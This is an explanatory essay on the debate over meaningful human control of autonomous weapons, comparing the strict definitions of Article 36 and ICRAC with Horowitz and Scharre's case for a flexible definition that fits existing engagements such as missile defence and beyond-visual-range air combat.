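# Meaningful human control across different weapons: the case for a flexible definition and the test of an informed, lawful decision

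## Weapons, autonomy and the law of attack

Meaningful human control is the degree and kind of human control over the use of a weapon that people consider morally or legally sufficient. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued since 2013 about what it should mean. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the American think tank Center for a New American Security, argued that a usable definition has to fit the many ways armed forces already use weapons, from soldiers storming a building to a ship's automatic missile defence. Critics of autonomous weapons had proposed stricter tests.

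### How an autonomous weapon finds its target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means using a weapon against it, and an engagement lasts from the decision to use the weapon until it takes effect. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch distinguishes these systems from other weapons by the fact that they act on sensor data rather than a human command.

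The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which works under a United Nations treaty, uses a similar description. Under its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), a system counts as a LAWS if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. No treaty fixes the definition yet. When the group adopted its final report in September 2026, Türkiye said it took the report's characterization as descriptive and open to later understandings, according to a United Nations transcript.

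*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes how sensor-fused weapons, which several armies already own, carry out an attack. The paper is by Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works against harmful weapons and takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to review new ones. A commander chooses an area and releases the weapon over it. The weapon's sensors search that area for an object that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. When they find a match, the weapon detonates and drives a projectile into the object. It hits the first object that matches, and the commander cannot choose which vehicle that will be after launch.

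Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, does much the same with radar. As Article 36 (2014) explained in a memorandum for diplomats, the missile compares each radar return with a target signature in its memory, rejects those that do not fit, and keeps searching until it finds a match or destroys itself. Users can program it to start searching only beyond a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated area. People control weapons like these almost entirely by setting the target description, the search area and the length of the search before launch.

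The stored description only stands in for the intended target, and Article 36 called it a proxy indicator. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, and the organisation warned that a sensor-fused weapon could treat one of them as a valid target and strike it. In the 2014 memorandum it added that neither the makers of such weapons nor the states that field them had published which civilian objects might match the profiles. There is some evidence that armed forces also saw this problem. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may fire) required a person to monitor a Brimstone engagement until impact, which led to extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final target. A missile's autonomy can therefore depend on how its crew uses it as well as on how its maker built it.

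Many ships, vehicles and bases have defensive systems that fire by themselves at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a person watches and can switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such supervised autonomous defences, which had by then been in service for decades. Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence, as the Turkish broadcaster A News pointed out in a November 2026 explainer. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warned that the limits on where and against what they may be used are loosening.

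Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, although newspapers often confuse the two. The pilot sits elsewhere, but a person picks the target and releases the weapon. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a British government statement about the Reaper, an armed drone that had released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs by October 2012. The government described it as "not an autonomous system" because every use of its weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

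Making a supervised weapon autonomous can take little technical change. A 2011 British defence ministry doctrine note, which Article 36 quoted at length, described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data. The airframe, sensors and missile could all stay the same, but a detection would lead to an attack without the supervisor's decision.

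Software that recommends targets is another separate category. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to produce lists of people and select military objectives in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian report on the United Nations talks, cautioned against automatically confusing these systems with autonomous weapons, because they help identify targets but do not carry out the attack. The ICRC also lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. A person still gives the order, but the dispute about autonomous weapons has spread to these systems partly because that person may do no more than approve what the screen shows.

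### Three duties in an attack

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to every weapon, however automated. Its many rules include a ban on weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, but the argument about human control relies mainly on three duties.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, and so to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take, before and during the attack, to spare civilians.

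Suppose a commander learns that a civilian bus is carrying soldiers to the front and will stop for the night beside a row of houses. Distinction permits an attack while the bus is serving the soldiers, which makes it a military target, but not if it has gone back to carrying only civilians by the time the missile arrives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a bus of this kind to show why some targets are riskier than others for an autonomous weapon, because a warship stays a military object but a bus may not. Proportionality then requires the commander to weigh the danger to people in the houses against the value of stopping these soldiers. Precautions might include looking again shortly before the strike, waiting until the bus is on an open road, using a smaller warhead, or calling off the attack when the soldiers get out.

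Measurement alone can't settle these questions, so someone has to judge each case. Article 36 observed that nobody can say in general when civilian harm outweighs military advantage, and that lawyers and governments disagree about what to count as either.

The British Ministry of Defence and Article 36 disagreed about whether a machine could make the legal judgments an attack requires. The ministry's doctrine note held that an aircraft firing on its own sensors would be "entirely legal" if its controlling system had appropriately assessed the legal principles, though the ministry conceded that distinction and proportionality would be particularly problematic for a machine. Article 36 thought this naive. It argued that the rules require moral agency from human beings, who are free to comply or not, and that better software does not supply that agency. Thomas Nash, the organisation's director,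 made the same argument to diplomats in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, saying that the law applies to human commanders, who have to judge the legality of each attack individually.

Horowitz and Scharre found the campaigners' definitions unrealistic in several respects, but agreed with them that machines are not moral agents and that people are the ones who keep or break the laws of war. Someone who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon has committed it personally, using the weapon as a tool. Both sides in the debate over meaningful human control therefore accept that people must be in a position to carry out their duties under those laws, but they disagree about what that requires.

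### Where the phrase came from

On 26 March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise the following month in *Killer Robots*, but asked what it meant. Nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon that operates without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so every weapon is already under human control in a minimal sense. Article 36 thought this clearly insufficient and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. It also proposed some minimum requirements.

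Article 36 claims in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) that it coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Horowitz and Scharre also credit Article 36 with the first use. Much of the phrase's appeal came from a worry about accountability. If a weapon picks its own targets and hits the wrong ones, the person who launched it did not choose those targets, and nobody may be held accountable for the deaths.

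The phrase soon reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The treaty's first meeting on autonomous weapons was an informal gathering of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, with delegations from 87 countries, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*.

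Accounts of that meeting agree that the phrase caught on. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* described the need to keep meaningful human control over targeting and attack as the main point of common ground. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group with a stake in the phrase, but Horowitz and Scharre, who had no such stake, also called it a major theme. There was less agreement about where it would lead. Christof Heyns, the United Nations investigator whose 2013 report had called for a moratorium on these weapons, told the Arms Control Association that the notion had attracted a lot of interest and needed further development. An American official told the association that it was premature to say where the discussions were heading.

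The term "meaningful human control" probably appealed to people partly because it left so much open. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked what people were supposed to control. It could be the whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, and delegates who endorsed the phrase might have meant different things by it.

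According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings continued until 2016, when the treaty's members set up the GGE to carry on the work. The group also decides by consensus. In November 2026, the members gave it two more years to develop an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

### The button and the light

Much of the early discussion was about whether a human being was "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the sequence from detection to firing, or "on the loop", meaning that a person watches the sequence and can step in. In its memorandum of November 2013, Article 36 argued that neither arrangement guarantees much control. Its example was a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Horowitz and Scharre used a version of the case, which they traced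 to the scholar Peter Asaro, in which someone is told to press a button whenever a bulb lights up, and each press fires a weapon. They also concluded that human control over the weapon is far from meaningful in this case, even though a human being fires it.

The arrangement would satisfy a rule that required only a human in the loop, or a positive human action before every shot. A person must move a hand as the last step before each shot, and could in principle refuse.

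A person might press a button to attack when a light comes on, without knowing that the light stands for a bus. They would also not know whether there are soldiers in the bus, who lives next to where it has stopped, or what the weapon will do when it gets there. Without this information, they cannot distinguish a military target from a civilian one, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, or take precautions. If the attack turns out to be lawful, that is due to whoever connected the light, not the person who pressed the button.

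Horowitz and Scharre placed a person who kills an enemy combatant directly, with a sword or bare hands, at the opposite extreme. Most of modern war lies between the two. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see looks much like the person in the room. The pilot also presses a button because of what a machine displays, and may have only seconds to do it. Horowitz and Scharre still counted the pilot as being in control, and few people have objected to such missiles for lack of human control.

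Controlling a weapon therefore takes more than pressing the button, and something else must separate the two cases. The difference might be that the pilot knows more about the target, understands the weapon, has time to think, or is able to stop. Each of these criteria has had advocates, and they lead to very different verdicts on weapons already in service.

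## The strict definitions: Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

Two organisations that want new law on autonomous weapons asked for nearly all of these things at once. Article 36 set out three requirements in April 2013, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) presented three conditions to diplomats in May 2014. ICRAC, founded in 2009, is a committee of experts in robotics, law, philosophy and other fields, and is separate from the ICRC, the Red Cross committee. The two definitions did not arise independently, since Article 36 noted in 2013 that its staff were part of ICRAC, and both organisations helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

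### Information, action and accountability

Article 36 wanted the operator, and anyone else responsible for planning an attack, to have adequate information of four kinds:

- the context in the target area
- the reason why any specific object has come up as a possible target
- the objectives of the mission
- the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that context

The list follows the legal duties fairly closely. An operator who knows why the software picked out a vehicle can check whether it is a tank or something else with a warm engine, as the rule of distinction requires. The operator needs to know the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects to judge proportionality, and can tell from knowledge of the area which precautions are feasible.

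Article 36 also required a human operator to take a positive action to start the attack. This excludes a weapon that attacks by default unless somebody stops it, even if the person watching is well informed. Article 36 (2016) later gave another reason for wanting a clear moment of human action: any investigation of a bad outcome will probably begin there, even if the cause turns out to be a malfunction or wrong intelligence.

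Finally, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Otherwise a well-informed person could start an attack that kills the wrong people and then blame the machine for choosing them. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack, so that one approval could not cover several attacks that each need separate thought.

How strict these requirements are depends on what counts as adequate information. Article 36 acknowledged that the argument that ship-mounted missile defences and sensor-fused weapons are lawful relies on operators understanding how the sensors work and controlling where and for how long they operate. It did not reject that argument, but it criticised the British defence ministry for giving no guidance on where the limits lay and warned of a slippery slope towards less human control.

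### Awareness, deliberation and a way to stop

Denise Garcia delivered ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) on the second day of the first expert meeting in Geneva. ICRAC described its three conditions as the minimum for meaningful control:

1. A commander or operator has full contextual and situational awareness of the target area, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning stage.
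2. Someone takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely.
3. There is a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

Situational awareness is a person's current knowledge of what is in the target area and how it is changing. ICRAC wanted it because wars produce many unforeseen situations that call for last-minute changes of plan, as when the soldiers get off the bus. ICRAC did not think an autonomous weapon could adapt to these situations predictably. An enemy who learned how the weapon worked could also trick it into firing at the wrong things.

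The second condition addresses the person who presses the button without thinking, and the idea that software could do the thinking instead. ICRAC argued that many targeting decisions are subjective, "particularly a justified decision not to fire", and that an experienced commander has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage by deliberation, which no calculation can replace. A means of aborting the attack is necessary because, without one, a commander who notices a change cannot stop the weapon. ICRAC also feared that opposing computer systems would interact unpredictably, and an abort switch gives some protection against that.

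The best argument for these conditions is that each seems necessary for a person to apply the law. A commander cannot judge proportionality without both information and time to consider it. Article 36 pointed out that the treaty rules on precautions refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the objective, choose the means and cancel the attack if circumstances require it.

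This argument, like Article 36's reply to the British defence ministry, does not depend on how good the technology is, but part of ICRAC's argument does. In 2014 ICRAC also argued that computers were unlikely in the foreseeable future to be able to distinguish civilians, judge proportionality or handle an adaptive enemy. Better machines could weaken those claims.

### The exception for missile defence

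In the same statement, ICRAC discussed what it called SARMO ("Sense and React to Military Objects") weapons, which are supervised autonomous defences that shoot at incoming shells and missiles. Its examples were Mantis, Phalanx and C-RAM. ICRAC held that these weapons "may be acceptable when used defensively against military objects", but asked for caution and international discussion before anyone expanded their role.

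ICRAC's reasons were that the systems repeat a small set of programmed actions and work in structured, predictable and fairly uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians is very low. It also said that they stay on a fixed base, which for ICRAC included a ship, and that people monitor them constantly and can shut them down quickly.

This is hard to reconcile with the three conditions. A ship's defensive gun has a means of rapid shutdown, and its supervisor may come close to full awareness if everything flying fast towards the ship is a weapon. But nobody has time to deliberate about each incoming missile, which is why navies automate these guns.

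The second condition restricts much less than it appears to if deciding in advance about a class of targets is enough. The officer who switches the system on can consider what will trigger it, who is nearby and how serious the threat is, and perhaps that decision could cover every shot until someone switches it off. But then a commander who releases a sensor-fused weapon over a chosen area could also claim to have deliberated in advance.

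ICRAC may instead have meant that these defences are acceptable without meeting the conditions, because an incoming shell is plainly a military object and the decision to attack it requires little deliberation. This reading fits ICRAC's reasons better, as most of them concern the surroundings and the low risk to civilians. But then the conditions are not a minimum for all weapons, and how much control a weapon needs depends on what it attacks and where. Horowitz and Scharre, who criticised ICRAC's conditions as unrealistic the following year, held a similar position.

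### Sharkey on fast and slow reasoning

Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, used psychology in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) to explain why people need time to deliberate. He had written about human supervision of weapons at greater length in *Staying in the loop* (2016). The guidelines begin with a standard distinction between two kinds of reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine or well-practised tasks, such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis. Deliberative reasoning is slower, and people use it for tasks such as making diplomatic decisions.

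Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person can override it by deliberating. But deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. The operator then falls back on automatic reasoning. Sharkey thought this unsuited to judging targets for four reasons, which he took mostly from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

- It suppresses doubt. If an ambiguous object looks like a legitimate target, automatic reasoning treats it as certainly legitimate.
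- It invents causes and intentions. People loading muckrakes onto a truck can look like people loading rifles.
- It tends to believe what it receives and then to look for confirmation. An operator who relies on it will probably accept a target that a computer suggests, which is automation bias.
- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle may seem hostile until a look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats.

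This is a good argument against hurried decisions but a weaker one against autonomy in particular, because a soldier with a rifle and no computer could also make the mistakes about the muckrakes and the goats, and only automation bias requires a machine that makes suggestions.

### Five levels of control

Sharkey then adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines, and gave a verdict on each level.

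1. **A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.** Sharkey considered this ideal. The person has full awareness of the area at the time of the attack, takes an active part, has time to think, and can call the attack off.
2. **A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.** This could be acceptable if the person really does assess whether attacking is necessary and whether any target on the list is permissible. Without enough time, or with too many distractions, the person could miss an unlawful target. A ranked list is worse, because people tend to take whatever is at the top.
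3. **A program selects a target and a person must approve it.** Sharkey rejected this because operators come to trust the computer and stop looking for contrary information. He cited an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.
4. **A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.** Sharkey rejected this too. A short deadline makes automation bias worse, and the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which he thought undermined legal presumptions that protect civilians. His example was the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war.
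5. **A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.** Sharkey found this unacceptable simply because the weapon is autonomous in selecting targets and using force.

Sharkey's distinction between choosing from a list and approving a single target is not entirely convincing. He allowed that time and attention could overcome automation bias when an operator reads a ranked list, but did not explain why they couldn't when the operator considers one proposal. The experiment's finding that people do worse with bad advice supports his concern about approval, but doesn't rule out that enough time or training would help.

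The scale also makes the problem of missile defence more serious. A gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches belongs at the fourth or fifth level, and Sharkey's guidelines contain no exception for it. He restated ICRAC's three conditions as five by separating awareness from the ability to react, and active participation from time to deliberate. He required awareness "at the time of initiating a specific attack".

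In a later ICRAC working paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) applied the levels more flexibly, through a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part sets the kind of shared human-machine control the law should require for each use, based on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. Such rules could require less human control for a ship's missile defence than for an attack in a town, while still fixing a requirement for each.

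### Roff and Moyes on control before, during and after an attack

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing paper for the treaty's expert meeting in April 2016. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a fire button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any substantive sense. They treated everything between these cases as open to negotiation, and used "meaningful" to mark a threshold that governments still had to define.

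Article 36 made the same point in a companion paper by Moyes and granted that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context and "effective" on outcomes, and because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

Roff and Moyes proposed four elements of control:

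- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon behaves as expected within known limits and fails safely, and the people who actually use it can understand its goals and constraints.
- **Accurate information.** Users understand the outcome they want, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.
- **Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention.** A person starts the process while the information is still relevant, and there is some way to intervene afterwards.
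- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people answer for what they did or failed to do, and so do the organisations that produced the system.

They spread these elements over three stages. Before a war, control depends on design, testing, purchasing decisions and training. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in that place against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Afterwards, there must be procedures for holding people accountable. A good interface or a competent commander is therefore only part of human control, and poor design can reduce that control years before anyone fires the weapon.

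The 2016 version is less strict than ICRAC's in at least two ways. It asks for accurate information rather than full awareness, and Article 36 conceded that armed forces already accept some uncertainty about where they attack and with what effect. It is also less strict about time. Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context, and that another system might intervene instead of a person. A person cannot deliberate in picoseconds, so this allows for fast defensive weapons in a way that ICRAC's second condition does not.

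Control in their sense comes in degrees. Article 36 argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon operating over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable and so less under control. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. This gives governments something to regulate but no numerical limit, and Roff and Moyes accepted that how much control is enough would be a political choice.

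### What the two organisations ask for now

Article 36 no longer treats missile defences as a difficult case. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons*, it classed Iron Dome, C-RAM and Aegis as autonomous weapons and argued that a treaty should regulate them without banning them. Meaningful human control is possible because users can understand what will make these systems fire and can control where and for how long they operate. The systems also attack munitions, not people.

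The treaty that Article 36 proposed would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Users of any other autonomous weapon would have to understand it and evaluate the context sufficiently, and limit the duration and area of its use enough, to apply existing law. The treaty would prohibit any weapon that they could not use this way. The word "sufficiently" has much the same role here that "adequate" had in 2013. Article 36 wanted governments to agree on general rules first and then test particular technologies against them, and did not expect a treaty to settle every case in advance.

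ICRAC has moved in the same direction. Its *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), delivered by Peter Asaro, follows the ICRC's proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Regulated weapons could target objects that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, as long as humans could safely supervise the weapons. In his 2018 guidelines, ICRAC's chairman, Sharkey, rejected both full autonomy and supervision that gives a human only a short time to veto, so ICRAC now seems to accept a kind of control for attacks on tanks that he ruled out.

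It remains strict about everything else. ICRAC opposed automated attacks on civilian objects even where the law would allow an attack because the enemy is using them, which would include the bus full of soldiers. It argued that proportionality involves the value of lives, homes and infrastructure, and that any numbers a programmer assigns to these are arbitrary. It also opposed autonomous weapons that target people, including soldiers. A weapon that destroys a tank may kill the crew, but a weapon that targets people is meant to kill them. ICRAC regarded the design of such a weapon as a moral judgment to kill, made in advance.

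ICRAC's attitude to flexible wording may have softened as well. In August 2018 ICRAC was glad to see governments abandon broad terms such as "appropriate human judgement". In 2025 it welcomed a GGE draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", although the passage it quoted also required a human to assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) had also called an earlier draft a good summary of the key obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control.

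Both organisations have extended their demands to software that recommends targets. ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) warned about systems that produce target lists faster than people can check whether the targets are lawful. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, called on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until there are international rules. They also wanted people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, and states to disclose which systems they use and what harm results. They described the pattern so far as more attacks with "scant human evaluation", but gave no figures. The halt they proposed is stricter than Sharkey's guidelines, which would allow a person to choose from a computer's list after proper deliberation.

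Both organisations belong to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons soon. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to turn the GGE's draft elements into legal rules, without the unwilling states if necessary, and complained that the draft did not deal with weapons that target people. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the coalition joined it and Amnesty International in November in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

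## The argument that the definition must fit many kinds of engagement

ICRAC had to treat missile defence as a special case in the same statement that set out its three conditions. Two months later, in July 2014, Scharre argued in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that ICRAC would need many more exceptions. He wrote that "vast swathes of existing weapons – to which no one presently objects" failed to meet ICRAC's conditions, and that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He proposed looking at existing weapons first and then working out what is different about an autonomous one, which he and Horowitz did in their working paper the following year.

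### The steps of the argument

The argument that Horowitz and Scharre made has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons they use today without controversy, some of which make civilian casualties less likely.
2. Such a definition would also miss its purpose. Campaigners say they are worried about future weapons, so a test that large numbers of present weapons fail cannot show what is new about autonomy.
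3. People control today's weapons in very different ways. They have different amounts of time and information, and they divide the decision among themselves differently.
4. People nevertheless have meaningful control in all of these cases.
5. The definition must therefore be flexible enough to cover them all.

The prediction about what governments will adopt may well be right, but a definition can be correct even if governments reject it. The argument depends much more on the claim that people already have meaningful control over all these weapons. Horowitz and Scharre hedged this claim a little, writing that the control in each case was meaningful "in one sense or another".

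Their conclusion also leaves open whether a flexible definition would be a general phrase that people apply differently to each weapon or a set of different rules for different weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who proposed such rules in their paper for ICRAC, agreed that a uniform requirement might be inadequate. They thought milder human control could be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons that operate in very limited surroundings.

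### Who decides, and how quickly

Horowitz and Scharre began with a commander deciding whether to send a squad into a building to kill enemy combatants. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, the local commander authorises the mission, and each soldier who enters decides whether to fire. The commanders may have time to think about the consequences, but a soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell whether the person inside is a civilian. Horowitz and Scharre considered all of these decisions meaningful and did not single out one as the point of human control.

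A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to attack. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a companion paper published a month earlier, described how a pilot attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot cannot see the other aircraft, even as a picture on a screen. A computer reports it, usually from radar data, and the pilot considers its height and speed, any electronic signal that identifies it as friend or foe, and the overall situation.

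Some missiles lock on to the target before the pilot launches them. Others fly to a point in the air and only then switch on a seeker, a sensor that searches for anything matching the target's description. This second kind carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot has chosen. The pilot has to launch it so that nothing else will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Attacks from the air on targets on the ground take three forms, and a different person has the main responsibility in each:

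- **A planned strike on a fixed target.** Lawyers, staff officers and commanders choose and approve the target beforehand. The pilot carries out the mission but did not select the target.
- **A threat that appears during a mission.** The pilot may have to decide alone, in very little time.
- **Support for troops on the ground.** A qualified controller who is with the troops may direct the strike and take primary responsibility for it.

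Computers help to find the target and guide the weapon in all three.

Naval commanders also rely heavily on computers when they fire missiles or torpedoes at something they cannot see. A cruise missile can take several hours to reach its target, so nobody may know exactly what is there just before it hits. Scharre and Horowitz explained that commanders decide based on the nature of the target and how likely civilian casualties are there. The Block IV version of the American Tomahawk has a communications link that lets users redirect it in flight, but many guided weapons are "fire and forget", meaning nobody can recall them.

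In each of these cases a person chooses a specific target or group of targets. This changes with supervised autonomous defences, such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems or the Russian Arena, which protects vehicles against rockets. People set the rules for what the system may fire at and decide when to switch it on, and then it selects the targets. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledged that the supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong shot, but can stop the system from firing again. The crew is also close enough to physically disable the machine if the software fails or an enemy hacks it.

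The count of at least 30 countries with such defences is uncertain. The March paper stated that all of them possess at least one system, but the companion paper's list covers countries that "employ or have in development" at least one.

The table compares the cases. "Recall" means stopping or redirecting a weapon after someone has fired it.

| Engagement | Time to decide | Source of the information | Who decides | Recall |
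|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers entering a building | Commanders may have time to deliberate; soldiers may have a fraction of a second | Orders and planning, then what the soldiers see | Senior commander, local commander and each soldier | Not after a shot |
| Air combat beyond visual range | Sometimes only seconds | Radar, identification signals and other sensor data | Pilot | Not with a fire-and-forget missile |
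| Planned air strike on a fixed target | Long enough for a formal targeting process | Planners' information, then the aircraft's sensors | Lawyers, staff and commanders choose; pilot releases | Depends on the weapon |
| Air strike on a sudden threat | Very short | Mainly sensors and computers | Pilot | Depends on the weapon |
| Air support for ground troops | Varies | Ground controller and the aircraft's sensors | Mainly the ground controller | Depends on the weapon |
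| Naval fire beyond visual range | Varies | Mainly sensors and computers | Commander | Possible with some cruise missiles |
| Supervised autonomous defence | Often too short to approve each shot | The system's own sensors | People set the rules and activate it; the system selects each target | Supervisor can stop further shots |

Armed forces automate missile defence because there is so little time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 20 km away. The missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 24 seconds at 850 metres per second.

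The crew has less time than this to decide, because the ship must destroy the missile at a safe distance. If that distance is 5 km, the faster missile reaches it in about 18 seconds. Six such missiles arriving together would leave about 3 seconds for each, and the ship's interceptors also need time to fly. A trained person could probably approve a single shot at the slower missile, but could hardly approve six separate shots at the faster ones. Scharre and Horowitz described such a rapid barrage as the threat these systems are meant to counter.

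### The catapult and the thrown stone

Horowitz and Scharre criticised ICRAC's demand for full awareness of the target area, pointing out that people have fought without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of that area since at least the invention of the catapult. They also criticised its demand for a means of aborting the attack, noting that people have used weapons they cannot call back since someone first threw a rock in anger. Arrows and bullets cannot be called back either, and commanders have only recently had projectiles that they can redirect or abort in flight.

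The catapult example is a good objection to the word "full". If meaningful control requires a commander to have complete awareness and the ability to react to any change, then nobody who fires at something out of sight has it, and neither does the pilot in the table. ICRAC could drop "full" and still require a commander to know a great deal.

The stone is a weaker objection because it lands almost at once. Very little can change while it is in the air, so it hardly matters that the thrower cannot stop it. Some modern weapons fly for much longer. Scharre and Horowitz compared two that attack enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so its users must fire it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies around searching for a target and then dives into it. It can search for at least 2.7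 hours, and the people who launch it do not know which radar it will hit.

Article 36 suggested in 2016 that a system operating over a longer period may need a way to be stopped, partly because information about its surroundings goes out of date. Such a requirement would exempt the stone but could still apply to the Harpy. The stone is therefore a counterexample to a rule that every weapon must have an abort option, but not to a rule that becomes stricter the longer a weapon operates.

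Cruise missiles complicate this answer, since they can also fly for hours and armed forces have long used versions that nobody can redirect. The difference is that someone has chosen the target. A bridge will still be there when the missile arrives, although a bus may be crossing it by then. Commanders have accepted that risk, but ICRAC could reasonably ask why they should continue to now that some missiles have a communications link.

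At first sight, Horowitz and Scharre's complaint that ICRAC had missed what is new about autonomy also applies to their own definition. Scharre sees the new element as the machine, rather than a person, selecting the specific targets, but the definition does not mention who selects them. Its three conditions cover an informed, conscious decision, sufficient information to ensure that the decision is lawful, and design, testing and training. Horowitz and Scharre themselves say that today's weapons already meet all three.

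Supporters of a flexible definition could answer that a definition of sufficient control does not also have to define autonomy. If a person cannot judge whether an attack is lawful because the machine chooses the targets, the definition will rule out that use of the weapon. If the person can still judge it, autonomy has not removed the control that matters. ICRAC would not accept this answer, because it also objects to some attacks that would be lawful.

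### Does past use show that control was adequate?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argued that armed forces have used air defence systems for decades without controlling them well enough. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems and examined five failures in which such systems brought down aircraft. Three were airliners, shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the other two were the friendly aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003.

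Bode and Watts concluded that operators had gone from actively controlling these systems to passively supervising them. As machines took over more of the work, operators were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They have little to do most of the time, but must understand a complicated system and correct it within seconds when it goes wrong.

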